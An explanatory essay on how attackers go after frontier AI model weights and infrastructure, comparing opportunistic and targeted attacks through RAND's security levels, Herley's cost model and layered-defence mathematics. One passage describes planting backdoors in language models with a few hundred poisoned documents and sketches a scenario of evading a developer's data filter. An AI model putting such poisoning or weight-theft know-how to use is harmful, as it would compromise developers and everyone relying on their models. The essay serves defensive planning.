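# Opportunistic and Targeted Attacks on AI Model Weights and Infrastructure

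## What is being protected, and what separates an opportunistic attack from a targeted one?

Criminals, commercial rivals and governments each have reasons to steal, tamper with or shut down some of what advanced AI companies rely on. The best-known target is the trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Other targets are the clusters of processors that train and run the model, the cloud accounts, the source code, the keys to all of these, and the outside firms that supply software and services. Security specialists usually divide attacks into two kinds. In an opportunistic attack, the attacker goes after anyone with a given weakness, such as an unpatched server or a leaked password. In a targeted attack, the attacker first picks a victim for what it holds, then looks for a way in.

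### The weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until it predicts text well. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) argued for guarding the weights first because they are the product of everything expensive about a model, including the processor time, data and engineering. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old now, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

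A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, he then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the fixed structure of layers and connections that the weights fit into. He may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

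A developer's safeguards no longer work once someone steals the model's weights. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained that a company can monitor what customers ask of a model on its own servers but not what people ask of a copy running elsewhere, and that a little further training removes the refusals the company trained into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves face none of the legal or commercial pressure that keeps companies careful. It also notes that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025.

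A high training cost does not necessarily make a model's weights valuable to a thief. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would earn much money. A state such as Russia lacks the hardware to undercut the original developer's prices, and if freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a couple of months, a buyer may as well wait. Banerjee sees a stronger motive for a lagging country to steal an unreleased model that could speed up its own AI research. Nevo worries most about people who want to do serious harm with a model, because it remains just as useful to them when a better one comes out. On these arguments, misuse and national competition are much stronger reasons to steal weights than resale.

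### Why ideas are harder to guard

RAND chose to focus on weights partly because it thought protecting them was feasible. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces. Few people need to read the whole file, and a company can put the model behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources that the company does not control.

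In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These ideas exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation. Experts at their workshop said that a discovery as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call. Ideas can also be worth more than weights. Stolen weights provide one model that works immediately, whereas a stolen training method improves every model its new owner later builds, if they have the processors, data and engineers to use it.

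Weights are still hard to guard. Customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so its owner cannot just keep the weights offline. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees. If all 50 can read the weights, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent.

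### The rest of the infrastructure

Specialists describe what can go wrong under three headings: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has altered the system) and availability (it works when people need it). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply all three to AI, with the theft of weights, a tampered model and a data centre knocked offline as their examples. A further aim fits none of the headings neatly, which is to use the victim's processors for the attacker's own purposes. Different parts of the infrastructure attract different aims:

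- Clusters and cloud accounts hold the weights while a model trains or runs. An attacker might copy them, or halt the service and demand payment. He might also just want the processors, to mine cryptocurrency for instance, in which case he need not care what the company makes.
- Code repositories and internal documents contain the architecture and the training methods, and often a few keys that someone left there by mistake.
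- Build systems turn source code into the programs that run on the clusters. A change slipped in at this point reaches every machine that installs the result.
- Training data matters chiefly for integrity, since whoever alters it can alter the model.
- Passwords and keys have little value of their own beyond the access they give to everything else.
- Vendors may hold copies of sensitive data, or have standing access to the company's systems.

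Banerjee and Aarne think that companies neglect integrity in particular. Outages quickly cost a company revenue, but a subtly altered model may go unnoticed. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase switches on. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An attacker can publish such documents where a developer collects its data without entering the developer's network, though access to the network helps. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal several engineers' logins, study how the company filters its training data, and then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the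 filter.

### How an ordinary intrusion runs

Attackers usually break in through several small steps. The first often involves a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or the token a browser stores after a login. In a phishing attack, for example, an engineer at an AI company might follow a link in an email and type her password into a copy of the company's login page. The attacker can then log in as her, and his login looks like that of an employee starting work.

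He first makes sure he can get back in if she changes the password, perhaps by registering a second key of his own (persistence). Her account can read some code but not the weights, so he searches the code until he finds an administrator's key in an old script, which he uses to gain wider permissions (privilege escalation). He then moves from the code repository to the storage system to the research cluster (lateral movement). There he finds a copy of the model that a researcher made for an experiment and left under looser rules than the original. RAND includes such forgotten copies in its list of 38 ways to get at weights.

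The last step is exfiltration, moving the stolen data out of the victim's systems. A terabyte takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so a company that watches its outgoing traffic has some chance of catching the attacker. A page of notes on a training method would take only a moment to transfer. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report 2013* (2013), based on cases that the company and its partners investigated, compares this phase to a burglary, in which searching the house takes longer than kicking in the door. Because an attacker has to complete every step, a defender can stop an attempt by blocking any one of them.

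Besides phishing, attacks can involve zero-days, insiders or the supply chain. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about or has not yet mitigated, so victims have no patch to install. Attackers use zero-days to break in, to move laterally through a network, or to get past encryption. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, or whose access an outsider has taken over, as happened to the engineer above. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software, equipment or services that they trust. For example, an attacker may corrupt an update that the victims then install themselves.

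### Two questions in one word

The steps alone are not enough to tell whether the attack on the engineer was targeted. The attacker may have wanted this company's model from the start, or he may have sent the same email to a hundred thousand people and learned only afterwards where the engineer worked.

Verizon's 2013 report classes an attack as targeted if the attacker chose the victim first and then looked for a weakness, and as opportunistic if the weakness came first. It rates difficulty on a separate scale, from attacks that an average user could manage to those that need advanced skills and extensive resources, so a targeted attack is not necessarily a skilled one, although everyday use of the word suggests that it is. Some attacks fall between the two categories. An earlier Verizon study, of breaches between 2004 and 2007, used a middle category for attackers who break into one retail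 chain through a certain piece of software and then attack a second chain because it runs the same software. AI companies also use much of the same software as one another, so the same thing could happen to them.

After North Korea's alleged attack on a Hollywood studio, the security writer Bruce Schneier classified attackers along two similar axes, skill and focus. *Sony Made It Easy, but Any of Us Could Get Hacked* (Schneier, 2014) describes unskilled attackers who try everyone, skilled attackers who try everyone, and skilled attackers who want a particular victim. It omits the fourth combination, attackers of modest skill who want a particular victim. *Types of Attack*, a CircleID article by the Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin, includes this combination. His example is spear-phishing, a fraudulent message written with knowledge of its recipient. He observes that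 the technique may be old, but researching the recipient makes it much more effective.

| | Little skill or effort | Much skill or effort |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker picks the victim for a weakness | A criminal scans the internet for servers with default passwords and breaks into whatever turns up | A state agency hides a backdoor in widely used software, then picks the valuable victims from among everyone who installed it |
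| The attacker picks the victim in advance | A criminal settles on one AI company, reads about its staff online and sends an engineer a convincing fake login page | An intelligence agency spends a year on one AI company, using zero-days and a recruited employee |

The top right cell is awkward because the operation changes from opportunistic to targeted partway through. In the SolarWinds attack, which Nevo attributes to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, a corrupted software update put backdoors into 18,000 organisations. The attackers then chose a little over 200 of them and directed each of those intrusions by hand. An attack that starts opportunistically is therefore not always the work of amateurs.

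The columns describe the resources an attacker used, which may be far less than he had available. Verizon notes that the difficulty of an attack reveals more about the defender's readiness than about the attacker's skill, since an attacker has little reason to use advanced methods against weak defences. In its 2012 cases, about three-quarters of the break-ins began with methods of low or very low difficulty. Yet a fifth of the breaches involved highly difficult work once the attacker was inside, a share that Verizon attributes to the number of espionage cases that year. An easy break-in is therefore poor evidence that the attacker lacked skill or resources. Rankings of attackers can also blur the distinction between opportunistic and targeted attacks. RAND's second category, "professional opportunistic efforts", is named for how attackers choose victims but defined mostly by their budget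 and skill.

### The planning question

A company cannot prepare equally for all four cells, because money, security staff and researchers' patience are limited. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the protection of ideas, found that the lower levels of security interfere very little with work. But their fourth level, meant to withstand the standard operations of leading state agencies, requires networks with no outside connection, rooms without wireless internet, remote work only from approved places, and staff who report their personal relationships. Their fifth level includes on-site living quarters. Some of these measures take years to put in place, so a company that waits for proof that it needs them will get them late. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures cost a great deal and that the need for strong security was real, but disagreed about whether the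 need justified the cost.

The assumed attacker also determines when a defence is good enough. Schneier points out that a company needs only to be harder to rob than the next one if the attacker will accept any victim. If a skilled attacker wants that company in particular, other companies' defences are irrelevant, and its own must be good enough to stop the attacker. A team that expects the first kind of attacker will spend its year patching software and securing logins and exposed servers, while one that expects the second will isolate clusters, vet employees and inspect hardware. Those measures will affect researchers' daily work.

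Few of the clients in Verizon's 2004–2007 cases had suffered a targeted attack, so its investigators wondered whether spending to defend against such attacks was warranted at all. But thieves mostly took payment card data from those clients, and one retailer's card numbers are as useful to a thief as another's. Only a handful of companies hold the weights of a frontier model. The rest of their security budget depends on whether that difference is large enough to justify planning mainly against a determined state, or whether defending against mass exploitation of common weaknesses should still come first.

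## When does it pay to attack everyone, and when to attack one victim?

Most internet users neglect basic security, and most of them come to no harm. In 2010, close to two billion people were online and security researchers knew many ways to rob them, yet only a small fraction seemed to lose anything in a given year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in his 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that this was because most attacks that would work on a given person would cost more than they brought in. The same reasoning helps predict who will attack a company that holds one very valuable file, at least among attackers who want money.

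### Two kinds of cost

Herley sorts attacks by how their cost grows. A scalable attack, such as a phishing email to everyone or a worm that spreads by itself, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then C(2N) < 2C(N), and usually far less. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, so C(2N) = 2C(N). Examples are researching an engineer before writing to her and standing behind her to read her screen. Herley also calls non-scalable attacks targeted. The two categories mostly coincide, because an attacker needs a reason to spend a week on one particular victim.

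The expression for the reward is the same in both cases:

R(N) = N × Y × V

Y is the yield, the share of attempts that succeed, and V is the average value of each success to the attacker. Profit is the reward R minus the cost C. When a mass attacker doubles N, the reward doubles but the cost barely rises, so profit more than doubles. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley as saying in a talk that in this situation "you attack everyone as often as possible".

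For the same money, a mass attack can reach almost a million times as many people as one that gives each person individual attention. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and supposes that it only broke even. An attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each person would reach 386 people for the same $2,800. In one experiment he cites, phishing emails tailored to the recipient fooled 72 percent of people, against 16 percent for generic ones, but this 4.5-fold gain is too small to make up for the lost reach. The spammer could afford to spend only about $0.00002 more per message for such a gain, so software would have to do all the tailoring.

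### Why value must be visible and concentrated

Suppose a mass attacker and a targeted attacker have the same budget, which lets them reach Nₛ and Nₜ people respectively. The targeted attacker does at least as well if

Nₜ × Yₜ × Vₜ ≥ Nₛ × Yₛ × Vₛ

or, rearranged,

(Yₜ / Yₛ) × (Vₜ / Vₛ) ≥ Nₛ / Nₜ

The right-hand side is the mass attacker's advantage in reach. The targeted attacker can make up for it with a higher yield or more valuable victims. A higher yield alone will rarely be enough, because yield cannot exceed 100 percent. If the mass attack already works on one person in a thousand, even a perfect targeted attack has only a thousand times the yield. Mass attackers also sell so many stolen passwords and hijacked machines that prices fall, while the targeted attacker's labour costs as much as before.

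A targeted attacker also needs value to be concentrated in a few victims and visible from outside. If everyone is worth about the same, choosing carefully gains him nothing. If a few people are worth far more but he cannot tell who they are, he is choosing at random and will get the average. Wealth is concentrated enough that about 98 percent of Americans are of no interest to him, since, as Herley notes, fewer than 2 percent have above-average wealth.

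An example with invented figures shows how the terms trade off. Each attacker has $100,000 to spend.

| | Scalable attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person attacked | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| People reached | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Success rate | 0.01% | 20% |
| Successes | 1,000 | 2 |
| Earned from each success | $200 | $100,000 needed to match |
| Total | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The mass attacker reaches a million times as many people, but the targeted attacker succeeds 2,000 times as often per attempt. To earn the same total, the targeted attacker must therefore make 500 times as much from each victim, or $100,000 compared with the mass attacker's $200. Even if all ten targeted attempts succeeded, each would have to earn $20,000.

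Visibility is a hard condition to meet. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calculated that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, he must find an outward sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Medical tests seldom come close to that ratio. A mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it. Many lucrative victims are therefore safe because attackers can't find them cheaply.

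### A frontier developer as a target

An attacker who targets a frontier developer can skip that search, because the company's name is public and it advertises what its models can do. Much of the value also lies in a single file. Suppose an attacker spends $1 million on one developer for a 5 percent chance of getting the weights. He breaks even if they are worth $20 million to him, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions that training costs.

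V, however, is what the thief can get, not what the owner paid for training. Herley stresses that getting into a bank account is different from getting money out of it. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief with a bank password also needs a "money mule", who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that the bank cannot recall. Mules are scarcer than passwords, so their supply limits the business. Buyers may be the limit on weight theft, if Banerjee is right that stolen weights would be hard to resell. A criminal who targets an AI company for profit may do better by extorting money from it or using its processors.

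The software that AI companies run is also more attractive to a targeted attacker than to a mass attacker. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observe that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times cheaper. Mass attackers therefore concentrate on popular software. Having few users gives a specialised program for running clusters some protection, but not from an attacker who is targeting the companies that use it. Carlini and colleagues also expect language models to cut the cost of tailoring an attack to each victim, which would weaken Herley's division.

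Mass attackers can also infect an AI company's machines by accident. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for every thousand machines infected, or less than 20 cents each. An AI engineer's laptop would have sold for the same price if the seller had not checked what was on it. A seller who did check could instead offer it to a buyer who wanted access to an AI company.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

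Herley confined his argument to crime for money and left open which victims have most to fear from other attackers. A state does not have to recover its costs. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues leave states out of their economic model because states already have the resources they need for sophisticated attacks.

An American indictment gives some idea of what a state will pay to read a chosen victim's email. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* (2025), the Chinese company i-Soon charged two Chinese ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These are allegations, and the defendants remain at large. The alleged victims included newspapers, a religious organisation and several foreign ministries. Herley rates ordinary email accounts among the hardest things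 to turn into money, and few criminals would have paid $10,000 to read a dissident's email. The ministries wanted the contents for political reasons, so they did not need to make money from the break-ins.

A state's costs also differ from a criminal's because the state has already bought many of its tools. I-Soon allegedly sold software for phishing, copying websites and cracking passwords, and it advertised an "arsenal" of zero-days. Once an agency owns such tools and employs salaried operators, attacking another victim mainly takes the operators' time. The agency can also reuse a zero-day for months. *Security* (2018), a paper on adjustable defences, cites a finding that a typical zero-day attack lasts 312 days.

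The supply of zero-days is still limited, and each use of one risks exposing it. According to the same finding, attacks through a flaw increase as much as 100,000-fold after the flaw becomes public, as mass attackers take it up. A state therefore has reason to save its best tools for the victims it most wants, which probably include frontier AI developers but not ordinary small businesses.

The indictment also describes an attacker who falls between Herley's criminal and a state. I-Soon allegedly carried out some break-ins on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data to various ministry bureaus. A contractor like this needs a profit but its customer does not, so weights that no criminal would buy could still be worth stealing on speculation if a government might pay for them.

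### How weak attempts add up

Herley's model concerns the attacker's accounts. A company also needs to know what a stream of feeble attacks does to its own chances. Let each of n independent attempts succeed with probability p. By the same arithmetic as for Nevo's 50 employees, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent and 1,000 attempts, this comes to 63 percent. With 3,000 attempts it is 95 percent.

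Any company with a server on the internet receives far more attempts than that, yet most companies do not suffer a break-in every week. The mistake is usually the assumption that the attempts are independent. If a server's owner has fixed the flaw a worm uses, a thousand copies of that worm amount to a single failed attempt. Mass attackers repeat themselves a great deal. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that exploit kits, which are packaged attacks that criminals buy from one another, drive millions of attacks with only three or four exploits in each recent kit, and that attackers reuse the same exploits for almost two years. If the thousand attempts use four exploits between them, and the company has a 0.1 percent chance of being open to each, its risk is about 0.4 percent.

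Phishing attempts are closer to independent because each employee decides separately whether to click, although one employee who reports the email early can protect the rest. If the attacker learns from each failure, the formula instead underestimates the chance of success, because later attempts are better than earlier ones.

AI could bring real attacks closer to the 63 percent case by making them more varied and more numerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures attack volume as the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. In its models, AI generally increases this volume but decreases it for espionage by the most capable attackers.

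### Layers of defence against growing numbers

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University took up the varied case at the 2026 meeting of the workshop where Herley had presented his model. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, supposes that an attempt has to get through several layers of defence, such as a login check, a firewall and a limit on who can read a file. If there are k layers and each fails with probability q, an attempt succeeds with probability qᵏ. The chance of at least one breach in n independent attempts is then

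1 − (1 − qᵏ)ⁿ

If each of ten layers fails 43 percent of the time, an attempt gets through all ten only about twice in 10,000 tries, and five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing a breach. Each further layer lets the defender face 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential growth in the number of attacks. It is debatable whether the increases are small in practice, because the company would need 17 more layers to hold the risk at 0.1 percent against five million attempts, and Lohn acknowledges that layers slow people down and annoy them.

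A defensive layer that an attacker gets through can also be useful if it delays him long enough for someone to notice. If AI sped up attackers and defenders by the same factor, each attempt would be as likely to succeed as before, but attackers could make more attempts each year.

Lohn's last model combines the two ideas and lets attackers learn. Once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for him, so he can work through the layers one at a time. Each try risks discovery, and if the defender discovers him, she throws him out and repairs everything. In Lohn's example, 100,000 such attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 tries to break, and the defender notices 5 percent of tries. To get through all 15, an attacker must make about 285 failed tries unnoticed, and the chance that even one of the 100,000 succeeds is below 5 percent. With 30 layers, the chance falls to around one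 in 100 million. With eight layers, a breach is almost certain by the same formula.

Lohn reduces this to a rule of thumb. If d is the chance of noticing a try, q the chance that a try breaks a layer, and A the number of attackers, the defences are viable when

(k × d / q) − ln A > 1

In practice the left side should exceed 1 by a few. The number of attackers enters only through its logarithm, so doubling A barely matters. An attacker's skill matters much more because it affects d and q directly. The defender might notice a stealthy attacker, such as an intelligence agency, on 0.5 percent of tries instead of 5 percent. Lohn's formula then gives that single attacker a 24 percent chance of getting through the same 15 layers, about five times the chance that at least one of the 100,000 ordinary attackers succeeds. If the stealthy attacker also needs only five tries per layer instead of 20, the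 chance rises to 74 percent.

The model depends on some generous assumptions. Attackers do not share what they learn, the defender who catches one repairs every layer, and the layers fail independently of one another. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain why independent failure is rare. If two detectors miss a share Q₁ and Q₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

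Q₁ × Q₂ + covariance

The covariance is large when the attacks that are hard for one detector to catch are also hard for the other. Suppose each misses 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10 percent get past both, and the second detector adds no protection. An administrator's stolen key can have the same effect on a whole stack of defences, since it may open several layers at once. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer for its strength against whatever is most likely to get past the others, which can make the covariance negative. Fifteen layers chosen without that care could count as far fewer in Lohn's formula.

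### Which setting is an AI developer in?

Herley considers the traditional textbook model of security appropriate in "high-assurance settings" but quite wrong for crime against the general public. The model has one defender and one attacker who will try everything, so the defender has to block every possible attack. But two billion users cannot each have a dedicated attacker, since they would outnumber even two million criminals a thousand to one. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a password based on a dog's name. Knowing the name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

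Frontier developers are in a very different position, because the groups able to give one company sustained attention may well outnumber them. If an engineer at one of these companies bases her password on her dog's name, an attacker can take the time to find out the name.

Some of Herley's advice would therefore mislead an AI developer. He suggests that the public can neglect attacks that rarely pay, such as reading someone's screen or keyboard from nearby, which he guesses might be worthwhile for one device in 100,000. A frontier developer's screens are likely to be among those few. But he also thinks nobody can neglect scalable attacks, because they reach everyone. That does apply to AI companies, whose email, laptops and cloud accounts receive the same mass attacks as any other firm's.

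The weights are thus close to a high-assurance setting, while much of the company around them is in the mass market. Herley shows that the textbook high-assurance case applies in full only if the prize is infinitely valuable or the attack costs nothing. Neither is true even for a state, which can also build its own model or wait for a free one, so making an attack more expensive is worthwhile even when the developer cannot make it impossible. The developer also cannot treat the two settings separately, because an engineer's ordinary laptop may be the way to the weights, and money spent on one setting leaves less for the other.

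Companies also have better evidence about mass attacks than about targeted ones. A company can count the phishing emails it receives and extrapolate from them with some confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They still want the company to state its judgement as a probability, however rough, so that others can see and challenge the assumptions behind it.

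## How do security-level frameworks rank attackers?

RAND's 2024 report on model weights puts rough probabilities on attacks that are too rare or too secret to count, which is roughly what Littlewood and Strigini recommend. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six in government national security posts. The rest were security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND used their judgements to build two matching scales, one for attacking operations (OC1 to OC5) and one for protection (SL1 to SL5).

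### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND began by listing 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords or bribing an employee. Others include armed break-ins, military takeovers and reading secrets from a computer's radio emissions. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented on the vector thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret.

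The experts then judged how likely each category of operation was to succeed with each vector. RAND's table scores these chances from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. RAND chose scores near the centre of the experts' answers rather than calculating strict averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

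These scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the protections that everyone can get, equivalent to SL1, so they don't give the chance of success against a frontier developer with better defences. Success means completing a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. If a theft needs three independent steps that each score 4, the whole attempt succeeds between 22 and 51 percent of the time. The scores also account for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. A military takeover scores only 2 even for the most capable states, presumably because they would seldom be willing to attempt one.

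RAND assigned each measure to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it guards against. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, and a programme for detecting disloyal employees first appears at SL3. Attacks through a machine's emissions score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, and the first protections against them appear at SL4. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, because some measures depend on others and some serve as backups.

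An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. Each score is for a single operation, and RAND warns that many operations together have a better chance. Ten independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each would all score 1, but the chance of at least one succeeding would be 65 percent.

### The five categories and the five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

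| Operation | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack everyone indiscriminately | SL1 can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups in untargeted or lower-priority attacks | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
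| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with sensitive access | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
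| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states most care about | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

The categories also differ in the resources an attacker starts with. An OC1 operation has no infrastructure of its own, whereas OC4 and OC5 operations can draw on state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. Budgets rise unevenly, increasing tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum. It estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and compares this with a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

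Each security level includes every measure from the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of standard products and good practice, which SL2 requires across the whole company. SL3 adds protection against insiders and reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4, the company no longer trusts ordinary hardware and software at critical points. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except where the model is serving customers. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Littlewood and Strigini's warning applies here, since eight layers may protect little better than one if they all miss the same attacks.

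RAND's promise of protection is more tentative for SL5 than for the other levels. In 2024, RAND said that nobody could achieve SL5 yet. Several necessary products did not exist, and RAND expected companies to need help from the national security agencies.

### How the choice of victim affects the ranking

Experienced hackers count as OC1 when they "spray and pray", attacking everyone to see what works. A capable group counts as OC2 when its attack is untargeted or a low priority, but as OC3 when it spends several months and $1 million on one company. The scale therefore ranks operations rather than attackers. It also combines how the attacker chose the victim with how difficult the attack was, which Verizon treated as separate questions.

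Similarly, at the top of the scale, one intelligence agency can run both OC4 and OC5 operations, and which of the two a company faces depends largely on how much the agency wants what the company has. A developer at SL4 could suddenly become under-protected if the agency's interest grew, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

There is a good case for merging the two questions into a single scale. A skilled group that sends the same email to a million people spends almost nothing on each of them, and by Herley's arithmetic it could not afford to spend more. A company that receives the email needs defences suited to the effort behind that attack, not to everything the group is capable of. A single scale also lets outsiders compare companies. RAND notes that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements, which can lead to very different ideas of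 good security. That may be acceptable when a firm risks only its own money, but RAND thinks the theft of a dangerous model would harm many people outside the firm.

The merged scale works less well when attackers pay once for the expensive part of an attack and reuse it on many victims. The SolarWinds attackers had the skill of a state agency but, as in an OC1 or OC2 operation, spent almost nothing on most of the organisations that installed their corrupted update. RAND notes that flaws in widely used software are costly to find but cheap to exploit repeatedly. One of its examples is the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. SL2 may not stop an untargeted attack like this, even though the definition of OC2 mentions untargeted attacks.

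Targeted attacks can also fall below OC3. A criminal who spends two weeks and a few thousand dollars on a fake login page for one engineer is running an OC2 operation, despite the word "opportunistic" in the category's title. RAND says that the titles are only examples and that the definitions override them. A company therefore can't tell from its security level alone whether it is ready for targeted attacks. It also has to consider how much effort it expects an attacker to spend.

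### How much can criminals do?

RAND's score table gives some idea of where the large differences between attackers are. Counting its entries gives the following totals, out of 38 vectors.

| | Vectors scoring above 1 (more than a 20 percent chance) | Vectors scoring 3 or higher (at least a 40 percent chance) |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 3 |
| OC2 | 15 | 5 |
| OC3 | 29 | 19 |
| OC4 | 37 | 29 |
| OC5 | 38 | 36 |

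By either count, the biggest jump is from OC2 to OC3, where 14 more vectors pass the threshold. Going from OC3 to OC4 adds eight by the lower threshold and ten by the higher one. The gap between a lone professional (OC2) and a crime syndicate or insider (OC3) is therefore wider than the gap between OC3 and a state agency's routine operations (OC4). The totals count all vectors equally even though some matter more than others, but they do suggest that a developer who prepares seriously for OC3 has already dealt with much of what a state might try.

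Even amateurs have at least a 40 percent chance of succeeding with three attack vectors: old software flaws, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and exposed passwords or keys. More capable attackers do better with all three. RAND gives the example of a breach at the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a patch more than two years earlier.

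RAND draws particular attention to eight vectors that are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Many companies may never have considered these, because they need no defence against them until they plan for states. The table in fact contains nine such vectors. The total comes to eight if one leaves out military takeover, which scores 1 for OC4 as well. The other eight are:

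- deliberate backdoors in the products that control access
- reconstructing a model from its answers
- reading secrets from a machine's emissions or similar by-products
- getting past a building's physical access controls
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-ins
- planting a job candidate
- what RAND calls organisational leverage attacks.

Against an average company, a syndicate or an insider (OC3) has at least a 40 percent chance of success with 19 of the other thirty vectors. The remaining eleven are military takeover and ten vectors that score only 2 for OC3, a 20 to 40 percent chance. Those ten include wiretaps, access to networks with no outside connection, and a large stock of zero-days. For wiretaps and stocks of zero-days, the score rises from 2 for OC3 to 4 for OC4.

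### Less agreement at the top

The scores for OC1 to OC3 are more reliable than those for OC4 and OC5, because RAND found much more agreement about what the lower-level attackers can do. Opinions on ordinary digital attacks were similar, but they varied widely on physical access, supply chains, spying and human intelligence.

The same pattern appeared when the experts discussed defences. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but their disagreement about SL4 and SL5 was more basic. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A middle position gives a developer little guidance on what to buy, because going beyond SL3 wastes money if the first group is right, and SL5 measures will not provide the protection their name suggests if the second group is right.

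More data might settle the argument, but most of it is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND takes this as a reason to suspect that its scores are too low. People outside government cannot check the experts' claim because those inside cannot publish their evidence.

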